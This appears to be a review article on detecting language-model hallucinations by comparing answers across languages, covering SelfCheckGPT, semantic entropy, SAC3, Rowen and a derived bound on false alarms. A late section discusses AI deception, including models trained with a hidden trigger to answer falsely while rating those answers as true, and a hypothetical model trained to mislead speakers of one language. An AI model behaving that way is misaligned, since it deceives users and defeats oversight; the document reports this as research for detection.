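# Cross-lingual answer disagreement as a signal of hallucination in language models

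## Hallucination and the use of repeated answers to detect it

A language model can answer the same factual question differently depending on the language of the question. For example, a chatbot might say that a certain bridge opened in 1931 when asked in English, but in 1947 when asked in Portuguese. At least one answer must be wrong, and the user can tell this without looking anything up. Cross-lingual disagreement, in which answers to the same question in two or more languages differ in meaning, is therefore a possible sign that the model has made up an answer. Several detection methods use this sign. They grew out of an older, simpler procedure of asking the question several times in one language and checking whether the answers agree.

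### What a detector has to find

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as output that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by evidence. This includes a summary that contradicts the article it summarises. In question answering, hallucination is mostly a wrong answer written as confidently as a right one. Researchers usually test for it with closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from what it learned in training, without search or a document to read. They take a collection of trivia questions, withhold the supporting text, and compare the model's answers with reference answers.

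A detector scores each answer by how suspect it is and flags those above some cut-off. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four wrong. The detector scores the wrong answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the right ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. With the cut-off at 0.5, it flags three answers, two of them wrong. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 2/3. Recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, is 2/4. The right answer that scored 0.7 is a false alarm. With the cut-off lowered to 0.15, the detector flags all four wrong answers but also raises a second false alarm.

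Most studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one. The example contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the wrong answer scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect scoring would give 1.

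AUROC does not measure precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, which a user would care about. For example, a detector might flag 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 300 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 180 wrong answers and 70 right ones, for a precision of 72%. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones, and precision drops to 24%. False alarms make up a larger share of the flags as the model improves, even though the AUROC stays the same.

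### Why a missing fact produces varying answers

A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares the openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Training text mentions Messi often, so the model gives "footballer" most of the probability. It has no comparable information about John Smith, so it spreads the probability evenly across professions. A sampled answer is then plausible but quite likely false, and the next sample may well be different.

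Birthdays are a clear example, because no pattern in the data links a name to a date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Their analysis implies that after the first stage of training, on a large body of text, a model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be roughly at least the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. Later training could in principle teach it to decline instead, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for benchmark scores end up rewarding guesses.

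A self-consistency check samples several answers in one language and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. If a model guessed birthdays uniformly at random, two sampled answers would match once in 365 times. Real models favor some answers over others, which makes chance matches more common, but the principle still holds. The check works best when there are many plausible wrong answers, and badly for yes-or-no questions, where two random guesses agree half the time.

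### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT, from March 2023, was an early version of the check that needs nothing but the model's text. Manakul and colleagues took one main response from the model, then drew 20 more responses to the same prompt at a higher temperature (a setting that makes the output more random). They compared each sentence of the main response with each of the 20 samples. One variant uses a natural language inference model, a classifier that judges whether one text entails or contradicts another, and the sentence's score is the average probability of contradiction:

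S = (1/N) Σ P(sample n contradicts the sentence)

Another variant prompts a language model to answer whether each sample supports the sentence, counts "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and averages the results. A sentence that 5 of 20 samples support scores 0.75.

The test, from 2023, used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly false. Random scoring would therefore get 73 out of 100 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure related to AUROC. The inference variant scored 92.5 and the prompting variant 93.4. Sampling takes a lot of compute, but the first few samples gave most of the benefit. With 4 samples instead of 20, the correlation between the prompting variant's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

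Semantic entropy deals with short answers more directly, by measuring how far the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, set it out as three steps: generate several answers, cluster those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the clusters. The clustering matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, and a measure that looked only at strings would take a change of wording for doubt. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question. Entropy is then

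H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Go back to the imaginary bridge and sample ten answers in English. Six amount to 1931, in whatever wording, three to 1947 and one to 1925. With natural logarithms,

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten with ten meanings would give ln 10, about 2.30. So 0.90 is moderate doubt.

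Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their main version weights each answer by the probability that the model assigns to it. The counting version described above did about as well, and it suits models whose providers release only text. The paper focuses on "confabulations", which are arbitrary errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes named G12D instead. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings.

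One of their examples shows how a false alarm can occur. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered 1 October 1998 in some samples and only 1998 in another. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse, so the two-way rule put the answers in separate groups and the detector flagged a correct answer. Any method that compares answers has this problem, and comparing them across languages is unlikely to reduce it.

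### Results from 2026

Those founding methods were tested on models that are now old. More recent measurements are mostly on small open models, and their results differ widely.

Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, tested both checks on 7,617 questions from seven datasets. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on four Llama and Qwen models, with five samples per question. Their question-answering average includes multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested two models small enough to run on a phone, using 200 closed-book questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also reports TriviaQA figures for small models.

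| Study | Questions | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | SelfCheckGPT-style check (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2024 | five datasets, six models | 0.79 on average | no figure |
| Bera and colleagues, 2026 | seven datasets, one model | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | mixed question answering, four models | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Mittal and Mittal, 2026 | TriviaQA, two models | 0.69 and 0.89 | 0.72 and 0.86 |
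| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, 2026 | TriviaQA, small models | 0.75 to 0.88 | no figure |

These methods seem to work better on short trivia answers than on a mixture of question types, but some of the spread in results comes from how researchers decide which answers are right. Mittal and Mittal's automatic marking accepted only 12 of 200 answers from Llama 3.2 3B and 5 of 200 from Qwen2.5 3B. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports that Llama 3.2 3B gets 64% of TriviaQA right. Mittal and Mittal ran compressed models, but compression seems unlikely to explain a gap that size. An AUROC based on only five right answers is also very imprecise. Even for the Llama model, their 95% interval for semantic entropy's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.86.

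The BEACON study is the most pessimistic of the group about agreement as a signal on its own, and its authors' response was to add more signals. They fed 31 features to a trained classifier, among them semantic entropy, the match between a direct answer and a reasoned one, and stability under a paraphrase, and reported an AUROC of 0.81. That figure needs some care. When they trained and tested within one dataset at a time, the results ran from 0.54 on yes-or-no questions to 0.75 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. No single dataset came near 0.81. The share of wrong answers varies from 27% to 85% between the datasets, so a classifier trained on the pool can gain just by telling which kind of question it has in front of it. (The single-dataset classifiers also had less data to train on, which may account for part of the difference.)

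The 0.60 may also be unreliable. Bera and colleagues tested only one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which is old. They counted an answer as right if its similarity score against the reference passed 0.85, a method they concede is noisy. One of their raw features, another entropy over clusters of answers, scored 0.28, far below chance. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so the feature is informative, but the low score suggests something odd in the feature or the labels.

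Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) raise a different worry in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, that entropy might only track how hard a question looks. On school mathematics problems, entropy separated a small model's errors from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.871, well above that of a difficulty measure. But on artificial arithmetic problems, a rule based only on the number of digits and operations did as well as entropy, without calling any model.

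As of 2026, the one-language check generally beats chance, sometimes comfortably, but its score depends heavily on the questions, the model and how the answers are marked. Showing that a second language improves on it therefore requires running both methods on the same questions and the same model. Comparing a new AUROC with one from another paper would show very little.

### The answer that is wrong every time

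Part of the shortfall exists because repeated sampling exposes only errors that vary between answers. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, the model will repeat it too, whatever the random seed.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats and errors that vary. They took wrong answers from four open models, drew 15 further samples for each question, and classed an error as repeated if every sample meant the same as the original answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. A value below 0.5 can be expected because a repeated error has zero entropy by construction, while many right answers show a little spread, so the detector ranks those answers as more suspect than the error.

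They also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, varying errors became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. This experiment cannot show whether the pattern holds for today's far stronger models, but if it does, asking the same question again will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

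*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already identified the problem and proposed a solution. Its example is the question "Is 3691 a prime number?", to which the correct answer is yes. The model under test answered no three times, twice claiming that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, and once that it is divisible by 7 and 19. These reasons are all false, but a check that compares only the answers finds perfect agreement. When asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", the same model said yes, as it did to two other rephrasings. A second model also said yes to the original question.

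SAC3 detects hallucinations by checking whether a model's answer changes when the question is rephrased. A language model rephrases the question ten times, and a further prompt removes any versions that change its meaning. The target model then answers each remaining version. The score is the share of these new question-and-answer pairs that do not match the original pair in meaning. The comparison must include the questions because "yes" to one phrasing can mean "no" to another, as with "Is 3691 prime?" and "Is 3691 composite?" An optional last step asks a second model the questions and adds its disagreements to the score.

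With GPT-3.5 as the target, rephrasing raised AUROC on prime-number questions from 0.66 to 0.99, but a model could have scored perfectly by answering "yes" to every rephrased question without checking whether the number was prime. Every number in the test set was prime, and the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves, all of them "no". The results on open questions are a better guide. Rephrasing raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.77 on a set of real search queries, and from 0.74 to 0.81 on questions that combine several facts. Cross-checking with a second model, Guanaco-33b, raised AUROC further to 0.88 on the multi-fact questions but lowered it to 0.73 on the search queries, so a second model helps only if it is good at answering the questions. When it is, there is reason to expect a benefit. Tan and colleagues found that, among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, the larger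 Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%.

Translating a question can be seen as a more drastic way of rephrasing it. Translation replaces every word while ideally keeping the meaning, and it doesn't require a second model. The model may also draw on different training text in another language, so an error common on English web pages won't necessarily appear in a Chinese answer. Rowen, a method from 2024, translates questions in this way, although a model can also give the same wrong answer in every language.

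## What disagreement between two languages does and does not show

Rowen prompts ChatGPT with the same question in English and in Chinese and searches the web before replying if the answers conflict. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024) write in *Retrieve Only When It Needs* that inconsistent answers across languages signal "a lack of certainty about the relevant knowledge". That may be true of many conflicts, but a conflict alone doesn't show it. Their argument starts from the finding that multilingual models do not always learn the same knowledge in every language, so a conflict could also arise because the model learned the fact well in English and not at all in Chinese.

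### Five premises

The detector checks an answer in one language, the source language, against an answer in another, the target language. Treating a conflict between the two answers as a sign that the source answer is wrong relies on five premises, and the following invented cases show that each can fail.

1. Both versions ask the same question. An American asks which team won the football championship in 2019, but the Spanish version asks about *fútbol*, which is soccer. The model names two different teams and is right both times.
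2. The question has one right answer. Asked for the emergency phone number, the model replies 911 in English and 112 in Polish. Each number is right somewhere, and the question didn't name a country.
3. The comparison of the answers is sound. The model names the same city as Florence in English and Firenze in Italian, and a program that compares spellings reports a conflict.
4. A fact the model knows is available in both languages. Only Slovak newspapers ever wrote about a village festival that began in 1962. The model answers 1962 in Slovak but guesses 1978 in English, so the detector flags a right answer.
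5. Invented answers differ between languages. The model has no idea who designed a minor iron bridge in France and guesses Gustave Eiffel in every language. The answers agree, and the detector misses the error.

If a model gives conflicting answers to a question in two languages, at least one answer is wrong, provided that both versions ask the same thing, the question has only one right answer, and the comparison of the answers is sound. The conflict alone does not show which answer is wrong.

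*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out this reasoning in general form. If the relation between two inputs determines how their true answers must be related, a model whose answers break that rule is wrong on at least one input, even if nobody knows the right answers. One of the paper's tests mirrored chess positions so that White and Black swapped pieces. In 0.4% of 400,000 positions, the superhuman engine Leela Chess Zero gave the two versions evaluations that differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from -1 to 1. The rules of chess guarantee that mirrored positions are equivalent, but there is no such guarantee for translated questions, so a person or another model has to judge whether a translation is equivalent to the original, and may judge wrongly.

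Agreement proves even less than disagreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both have a perfect score, whereas complete agreement is compatible with any score. Suppose a model's English and Portuguese answers conflict on 20 of 100 questions. At least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong, and those errors could all be in English, all in Portuguese, or in any mixture. If the answers had agreed on all 100 questions, the model could have got everything right or everything wrong.

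Checks in a single language also depend on a clear question with one right answer. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of related questions, each with a version that had one right answer, a version that had several acceptable answers, and a version that lacked a key detail. They scored detectors on choosing which answers to reject, with 0 for random choice and 1 for ideal choice. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the single-answer questions and 0.43 on those with several acceptable answers. Answers to the latter can vary and still be right, as when a model names different desert animals.

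Leaving out a detail had the opposite effect. The models picked one reading of the question and stuck to it, so their answers looked more certain than they should have. A translation might push the model towards a different reading, and the disagreement between languages would then expose an ambiguity that repeated sampling in English would miss. The disagreement would be a good reason to ask the user what they meant, but it wouldn't show that the model had invented anything.

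A detector should also compare only the final answers. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of six models across seven languages, using only pairs in which both final answers were correct. The average similarity of the reasoning steps was between 0.50 and 0.63, on a scale where 0 is typical of unrelated sentences and 1 is typical of direct translations. A detector that compared whole explanations could therefore find conflicts in many cases where both answers are correct.

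### From a conflict to evidence against one answer

If a model's English and Portuguese answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, but a user who received the English answer wants to know whether that one is wrong. A conflict is evidence against the English answer only if conflicts are more common when that answer is wrong than when it is right. Whether they are depends on the premises about the model's knowledge. If the model can retrieve the same facts in both languages, conflicts will be rare when the English answer is right. If its fabricated answers differ between languages, conflicts will be common when the English answer is wrong.

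Suppose the bridge from the earlier example really did open in 1931. There are five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Source answer | Target answer | Flag? | Is the flag deserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1931 | 1931 | No | No flag, correctly |
| Only the source right | 1931 | 1947 | Yes | No, a false alarm |
| Only the target right | 1947 | 1931 | Yes | Yes |
| Both wrong alike | 1947 | 1947 | No | No flag, so a missed error |
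| Both wrong differently | 1947 | 1925 | Yes | Yes |

Even when the detector correctly flags an answer, the target answer may be no better. If the two answers are wrong in different ways, a system that substitutes the target answer replaces one error with another.

The detector would flag every wrong source answer and no right ones if two conditions held. First, the model would have to answer a question correctly in both languages whenever it could in one, so there would be no cases where only the source answer is right. Second, its wrong answers in the two languages would always have to differ, so there would be no cases where both answers are wrong and the same. Real models meet neither condition, and we can calculate a minimum number of false alarms from accuracy in the two languages alone.

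### A floor on false alarms

The bound below comes from counting the outcomes in the table, not from a published experiment. It holds if the questions match across the two languages, each question has one right answer, and the answers are compared without error. Let a_s be the share of questions the model gets right in the source language and a_t the share in the target language.

A right source answer escapes a flag only if the target answer is also right. That can happen on at most a_t of the questions, so when the source is the more accurate language, at least a_s − a_t of them produce a false alarm. As a share of the right source answers, this is

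false-alarm rate ≥ (a_s − a_t) / a_s = 1 − a_t/a_s

Now suppose the detector catches every wrong source answer, which make up 1 − a_s of the total. Precision, the share of flags that are deserved, still cannot exceed

precision ≤ (1 − a_s) / [(1 − a_s) + (a_s − a_t)] = (1 − a_s) / (1 − a_t)

If the model is 90% accurate in the source language and 60% accurate in the target, the detector flags at least a third of the right answers, and its precision cannot exceed 25%. If target accuracy is 88% instead, the detector flags at least about 2% of the right answers, and its precision cannot exceed about 83%. If the model is at least as accurate in the target language as in the source, the two accuracies no longer limit either figure.

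A precision of 25% can still be useful. One answer in ten was wrong overall, so a flagged answer would be two and a half times as likely to be wrong as the average answer. If the system responds to a flag with a web search, as Rowen does, three unnecessary searches for each useful one may be acceptable. If it refuses to answer instead, it would withhold three right answers for every wrong one.

The ceiling also assumes the best case, in which the target language fails on every question the source fails on. The next table compares that case with one in which the errors are unrelated, so the target is equally likely to be right whether or not the source is. The table covers 1,000 questions, of which the source gets 900 right, and assumes that the two languages never give the same wrong answer.

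| | Target 60%, best case | Target 60%, unrelated errors | Target 88%, best case | Target 88%, unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 540 | 880 | 792 |
| Only the source right (false alarms) | 300 | 360 | 20 | 108 |
| Only the target right | 0 | 60 | 0 | 88 |
| Both wrong differently | 100 | 40 | 100 | 12 |
| Precision | 25% | 22% | 83% | 48% |

Errors unrelated to those in the source language here cut the precision of the stronger target language from 83% to 48%. For a given target accuracy, each question that the source gets wrong and the target gets right leaves one fewer correct source answer that the target can confirm. Ideally, then, the model lacks the same facts in both languages but guesses differently in each.

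### The bound applied to real accuracies

Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, report figures that can be used to test this reasoning. Jev is a model that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of judgments instead of writing text. The researchers gave it 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages, presented each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and asked whether the proposed answer was correct. Jev's verdicts were right 93.6% of the time in English and 74.9% in Yoruba, and the verdicts in the two languages matched in 77.5% of cases.

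When two yes-or-no verdicts conflict, exactly one is wrong, so these three figures determine how often each language was right when they disagreed. The two languages disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and English was right more often by 18.7 percentage points (93.6 minus 74.9). English alone was therefore right in 20.6% of cases and Yoruba alone in 1.9%. If a detector had used Yoruba to check the English verdicts, about 8% of its flags would have marked a wrong English verdict. Since 6.4% of all English verdicts were wrong, a flag would have given the user almost no information.

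If a user had instead received the Yoruba verdict, the same conflicts would have correctly flagged an error about 92% of the time. Such a user might do even better to use the English verdict and skip the comparison. A conflict alone doesn't show which answer is wrong, but anyone who knows that the model is much weaker in one language has good reason to suspect the answer in that language first.

The pattern extends beyond Yoruba, though Yoruba is an extreme case. Across the study's seven low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training, an average of 10.5% of verdicts changed from right in English to wrong in the other language, and only 1.4% changed from wrong to right. However, Jev scored 92.9% in Albanian, one of the seven, and matched its English verdicts there 96.8% of the time. By the same calculation, about 39% of the flags from an Albanian check would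 have been correct. The model's measured accuracy in a language is thus a better guide to how reliable the flags are than the amount of training text.

GPT-6.1 was right 97.3% of the time in English and 93.1% in Yoruba, which lowers the floor on false alarms to about 4%, compared with 20% for Jev. But a stronger model also leaves fewer errors to catch. Only 2.7% of GPT-6.1's English verdicts were wrong, so precision could not exceed 39% even on open questions with the same accuracies.

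These figures probably understate how well a detector would work on open questions. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so a Yoruba check can catch an English error only if the Yoruba answer is right. On open questions, a wrong Yoruba answer can also catch the error if it differs from the English one.

### Choosing the second language

The bound is a reason to choose a target language in which the model is accurate. For checking an English answer, that could be another major language, such as Spanish or German. However, web pages in major languages often repeat one another, so the model may have learned the same mistakes in each. It might repeat fewer of its English mistakes in a more distant language, but it is likely to know less in that language.

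Suppose again that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong in the source language. In one target language, it is 88% accurate but repeats 40 of those errors word for word. A detector that uses this language catches 60 errors and raises at least 20 false alarms, so its precision is at most 75%. In another target language, the model is 60% accurate and repeats only 5 of the errors. The detector then catches up to 95 errors but raises at least 300 false alarms, so its precision is at most about 24%. The weaker language suits a system that can easily look things up, while the stronger one suits a system that withholds or marks its answers.

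Some evidence suggests that other languages add independent information. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) used language models as judges and counted an example as solved if the judgment in any of several languages was correct. This score kept rising as languages were added, while the equivalent score for repeated samples in one language soon levelled off. But random variation also raises the score. A judge that guessed at random between two options in each of five languages would be right at least once on 97% of examples. So the result shows that judgments vary more between languages than within one, but it can't show how much of that variation a detector could use.

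*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, and found that this was more common among individually accurate models and among models from the same developer. If languages behave similarly, the language pairs with the fewest false alarms will also tend to have the most shared errors. Two languages within one model also share a developer, an architecture and weights, which is a reason to expect many shared errors. This is an argument by analogy, though, and how often languages share errors has to be measured directly.

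### Error, low confidence, fabrication and deceit

Even when a conflict reveals an error, it doesn't show where the error came from. Suppose a model outputs 1931 in all ten English samples and 1947 in all ten Portuguese ones. At least one answer must be wrong, but repeated sampling finds no uncertainty in either language. The model may not have fabricated anything, because 1947 could come from a mistaken Portuguese web page.

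Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for arbitrary errors. They exclude errors learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward, although all of these can look similar from outside. An answer that changes with the language may not be arbitrary, because the language, unlike the random seed, can affect which training text the model draws on. Disagreement between languages would be a better sign of fabrication if the model's answers also varied widely within the source language.

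Conflict is more closely related to low confidence. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) analysed a model whose preferences among possible answers are the same in both languages but weaker in the target language. They proved that the model's minimum possible confidence in the target language rises with its confidence in the source language. For example, if there are ten possible answers and the raw scores from which the model computes their probabilities are halved in the target language, an answer with a probability of 99% in the source language keeps at least 77%, but one that starts at 60% is guaranteed only 29%. In their experiments, the model's answers in the two languages also agreed more often when it was more confident in the source language.

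A conflict between answers in two languages is partly a sign of doubt about the answer being checked, but the model may be unsure only in the other language. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gave the right year, 1992, when asked in Hindi when the Indian sports organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, but it was often wrong when asked in Hebrew. A detector that checked the Hindi answer against a Hebrew one would have picked up uncertainty in Hebrew that had no bearing on the answer the user received.

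None of this shows that a model meant to deceive anyone. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement one believes to be false with the intention that the listener accept it as true. A conflict between languages is evidence of neither the belief nor the intention. To find out what a model believes, Ren and colleagues ask it about the same fact several times without any pressure to lie. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief about that fact and do not count its statement as a lie. Under that rule, conflicting answers to a neutral question would count against concluding that the model lied.

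Other researchers are similarly cautious. *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for statements that a model believes to be false and leaves intent aside, but concedes that it is hard to say in general what a model believes. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) distinguishes deception from hallucination and defines deception without mentioning intent, because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

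Both lying and guessing can produce inconsistent answers. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help expose lies, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. They may be right, but a model trained to mislead only Portuguese speakers could give exactly the same pair of answers as a model that had never learned the fact in Portuguese.

Telling those two models apart requires other evidence. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely their own answers were to be true. Low ratings identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.89 in tests where nobody had told the model to say anything false. However, some models trained to answer falsely in response to a hidden trigger rated their false answers as likely to be true.

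## Asking the same question in two languages: the Rowen method and its results

Rowen searches the web only when a model's English and Chinese answers conflict, because searching on every question is slow and irrelevant results can lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ding and colleagues built and tested the method on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), which is very weak by 2026 standards.

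### From a question to a score

Rowen works in six steps:

1. The model reasons through the question and gives a short first answer. The prompt tells it to check whether the question rests on a false assumption.
2. It rephrases the question six times, at temperature 1 so that the wordings vary.
3. It answers each rephrasing in English at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness.
4. It translates the six rephrasings into Chinese and answers each one in Chinese, again at temperature 0.
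5. It compares each English answer with the Chinese answer to the same rephrasing, and outputs "True" if they mean the same and "False" if they don't.
6. If the share of "True" verdicts falls below a threshold, the model searches the web and revises its first answer. Otherwise the first answer stands.

That share is the consistency score:

Z_CL = (1/k) Σ C(P_j, P_j^T)

Here k is the number of rephrasings, P_j is the j-th English question with its answer, P_j^T is its Chinese counterpart, and C is 1 for "True" and 0 for "False".

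Take the imaginary bridge that opened in 1931, and suppose that the model's first answer is 1931. Its answers to the six rephrasings might be:

| Rephrasing | English answer | Chinese answer | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1931 | 1931 | 1 |
| 2 | 1931 | 1947 | 0 |
| 3 | 1931 | 1947 | 0 |
| 4 | 1931 | 1931 | 1 |
| 5 | 1947 | 1947 | 1 |
| 6 | 1931 | 1925 | 0 |

The score is 3/6 = 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that gave Ding and colleagues their best results, so the model would search. With six pairs the score can take only seven values, and a threshold of 0.6 means that the model searches when at least three pairs conflict.

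In the fifth row, the English answer contradicts the other five English answers, but it still counts as agreement because the Chinese answer to the same rephrasing is also 1947. Rowen never compares the English answers with one another or with the first answer, which is the one the user would receive. If the first answer had been 1925, the score would still be 0.5. The score therefore measures how stable the model's knowledge of the topic is across the two languages, rather than anything specific to the answer being checked. A few extra comparisons among the English answers would have added a one-language check.

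Once the score triggers a search, the model writes a query for each rephrasing, sends the queries to Google and collects the most relevant snippets. It then receives a final prompt containing the question, its original reasoning, its first answer and the snippets, with an instruction to correct the answer. In the bridge example, the snippets would presumably confirm 1931, and the false alarm would only delay the answer.

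A variant replaces the second language with a second model. Qwen-Max, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answers the same six English rephrasings, and ChatGPT judges whether Qwen's answers match its own. The best threshold for this score, Z_CM, was 0.8, so two conflicts out of six are enough to trigger a search. The hybrid version adds the two scores:

Z_Hybrid = Z_CL + α Z_CM

The weight α worked best at 1, so the hybrid score ranges from 0 to 2 and needs its own threshold. If Qwen matched ChatGPT on five of the six bridge questions, the hybrid score would be 0.50 + 0.83 = 1.33.

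### Results with GPT-3.5

Ding and colleagues ran their main tests on two datasets, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA. TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions, and the researchers used a fine-tuned language model to classify each answer as truthful or not. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The researchers used a random sample of 500 of these questions.

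| Method | TruthfulQA, truthful answers (%) | StrategyQA, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT unaided | 47.92 | 61.40 |
| Multi-agent debate | 50.83 | 65.73 |
| LUQ | 55.08 | 71.00 |
| Rowen, second model only | 56.29 | 72.40 |
| Rowen, second language only | 57.39 | 74.00 |
| Rowen, both checks | 59.34 | 75.60 |

The language check alone raised the TruthfulQA score by about 9 percentage points and StrategyQA accuracy by almost 13. It did slightly better than the second model on both datasets, and the two together did best.

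On TruthfulQA, the hybrid scored 59.34, while LUQ, a self-consistency check in one language, scored 55.08. The hybrid's gain over LUQ is therefore 4.3 percentage points, or 7.7% in relative terms. The paper also reports a 16.74% gain over the strongest baseline, but that figure is the relative gain over multi-agent debate, which scored 50.83, lower than LUQ. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model argue until they settle on an answer.

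On TruthfulQA, the language check on its own beat LUQ by only 2.3 points, or about 19 answers out of 817, which could easily be chance. On StrategyQA, it led by 3 points, or 15 answers out of 500. LUQ's score suggests that much of Rowen's improvement over unaided ChatGPT was possible without a second language.

Ding and colleagues also tested questions with short factual answers, which are closer to ordinary closed-book questions. With the language check, 66.5% of answers on TriviaQA exactly matched a reference answer, as did 38.1% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Two earlier methods for searching selectively scored lower. FLARE, which searches when the model gives its own words a low probability, scored 59.0% and 32.5%. Adaptive-RAG, which uses a classifier to predict a question's complexity, scored 58.0% and 35.0%. The comparison has no score for ChatGPT without search,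 so it doesn't show how much any of the three methods helped.

### Why better final answers do not measure detection

All these scores describe answers after the model has had a chance to search, so they depend on the quality of the search as well as on the detector. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, w the share of all questions on which the detector correctly flags a wrong answer, and f the share on which it raises a false alarm. If searching repairs a fraction r of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of the flagged right ones, then

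final accuracy = a + r·w − d·f

Suppose a model gets 480 of 1,000 questions right, and that searching repairs 60% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A decent detector flags 170 wrong answers and 60 right ones, which brings the number of right answers to 480 + 102 − 6 = 576. A coin toss flags half of each group, 260 wrong answers and 240 right ones, which brings it to 480 + 156 − 24 = 612. The coin toss can't detect errors, but it produces more right answers because it triggers more searches. Under these assumptions, a search is worthwhile whenever the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds 0.1 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 14%, so the best policy would be to search every time.

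Real searches were probably less reliable than that. Factool, a system that checks answers against outside evidence, averaged 12.5 retrieval calls per TruthfulQA question but scored 34.5, far below unaided ChatGPT. Rowen's own TruthfulQA score rose as the threshold went from 0.2 to 0.6, then fell as a higher threshold triggered more searches. So Rowen's gains probably didn't come merely from searching a lot.

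To measure the detector's own contribution, the researchers would have needed to run the same pipeline with no searches, with a search for every question, and with searches on randomly chosen questions. The run without searches matters most because Rowen's first prompt includes an instruction to look for false assumptions, which suits a dataset of misconceptions, and some of the gain over unaided ChatGPT may come from that prompt.

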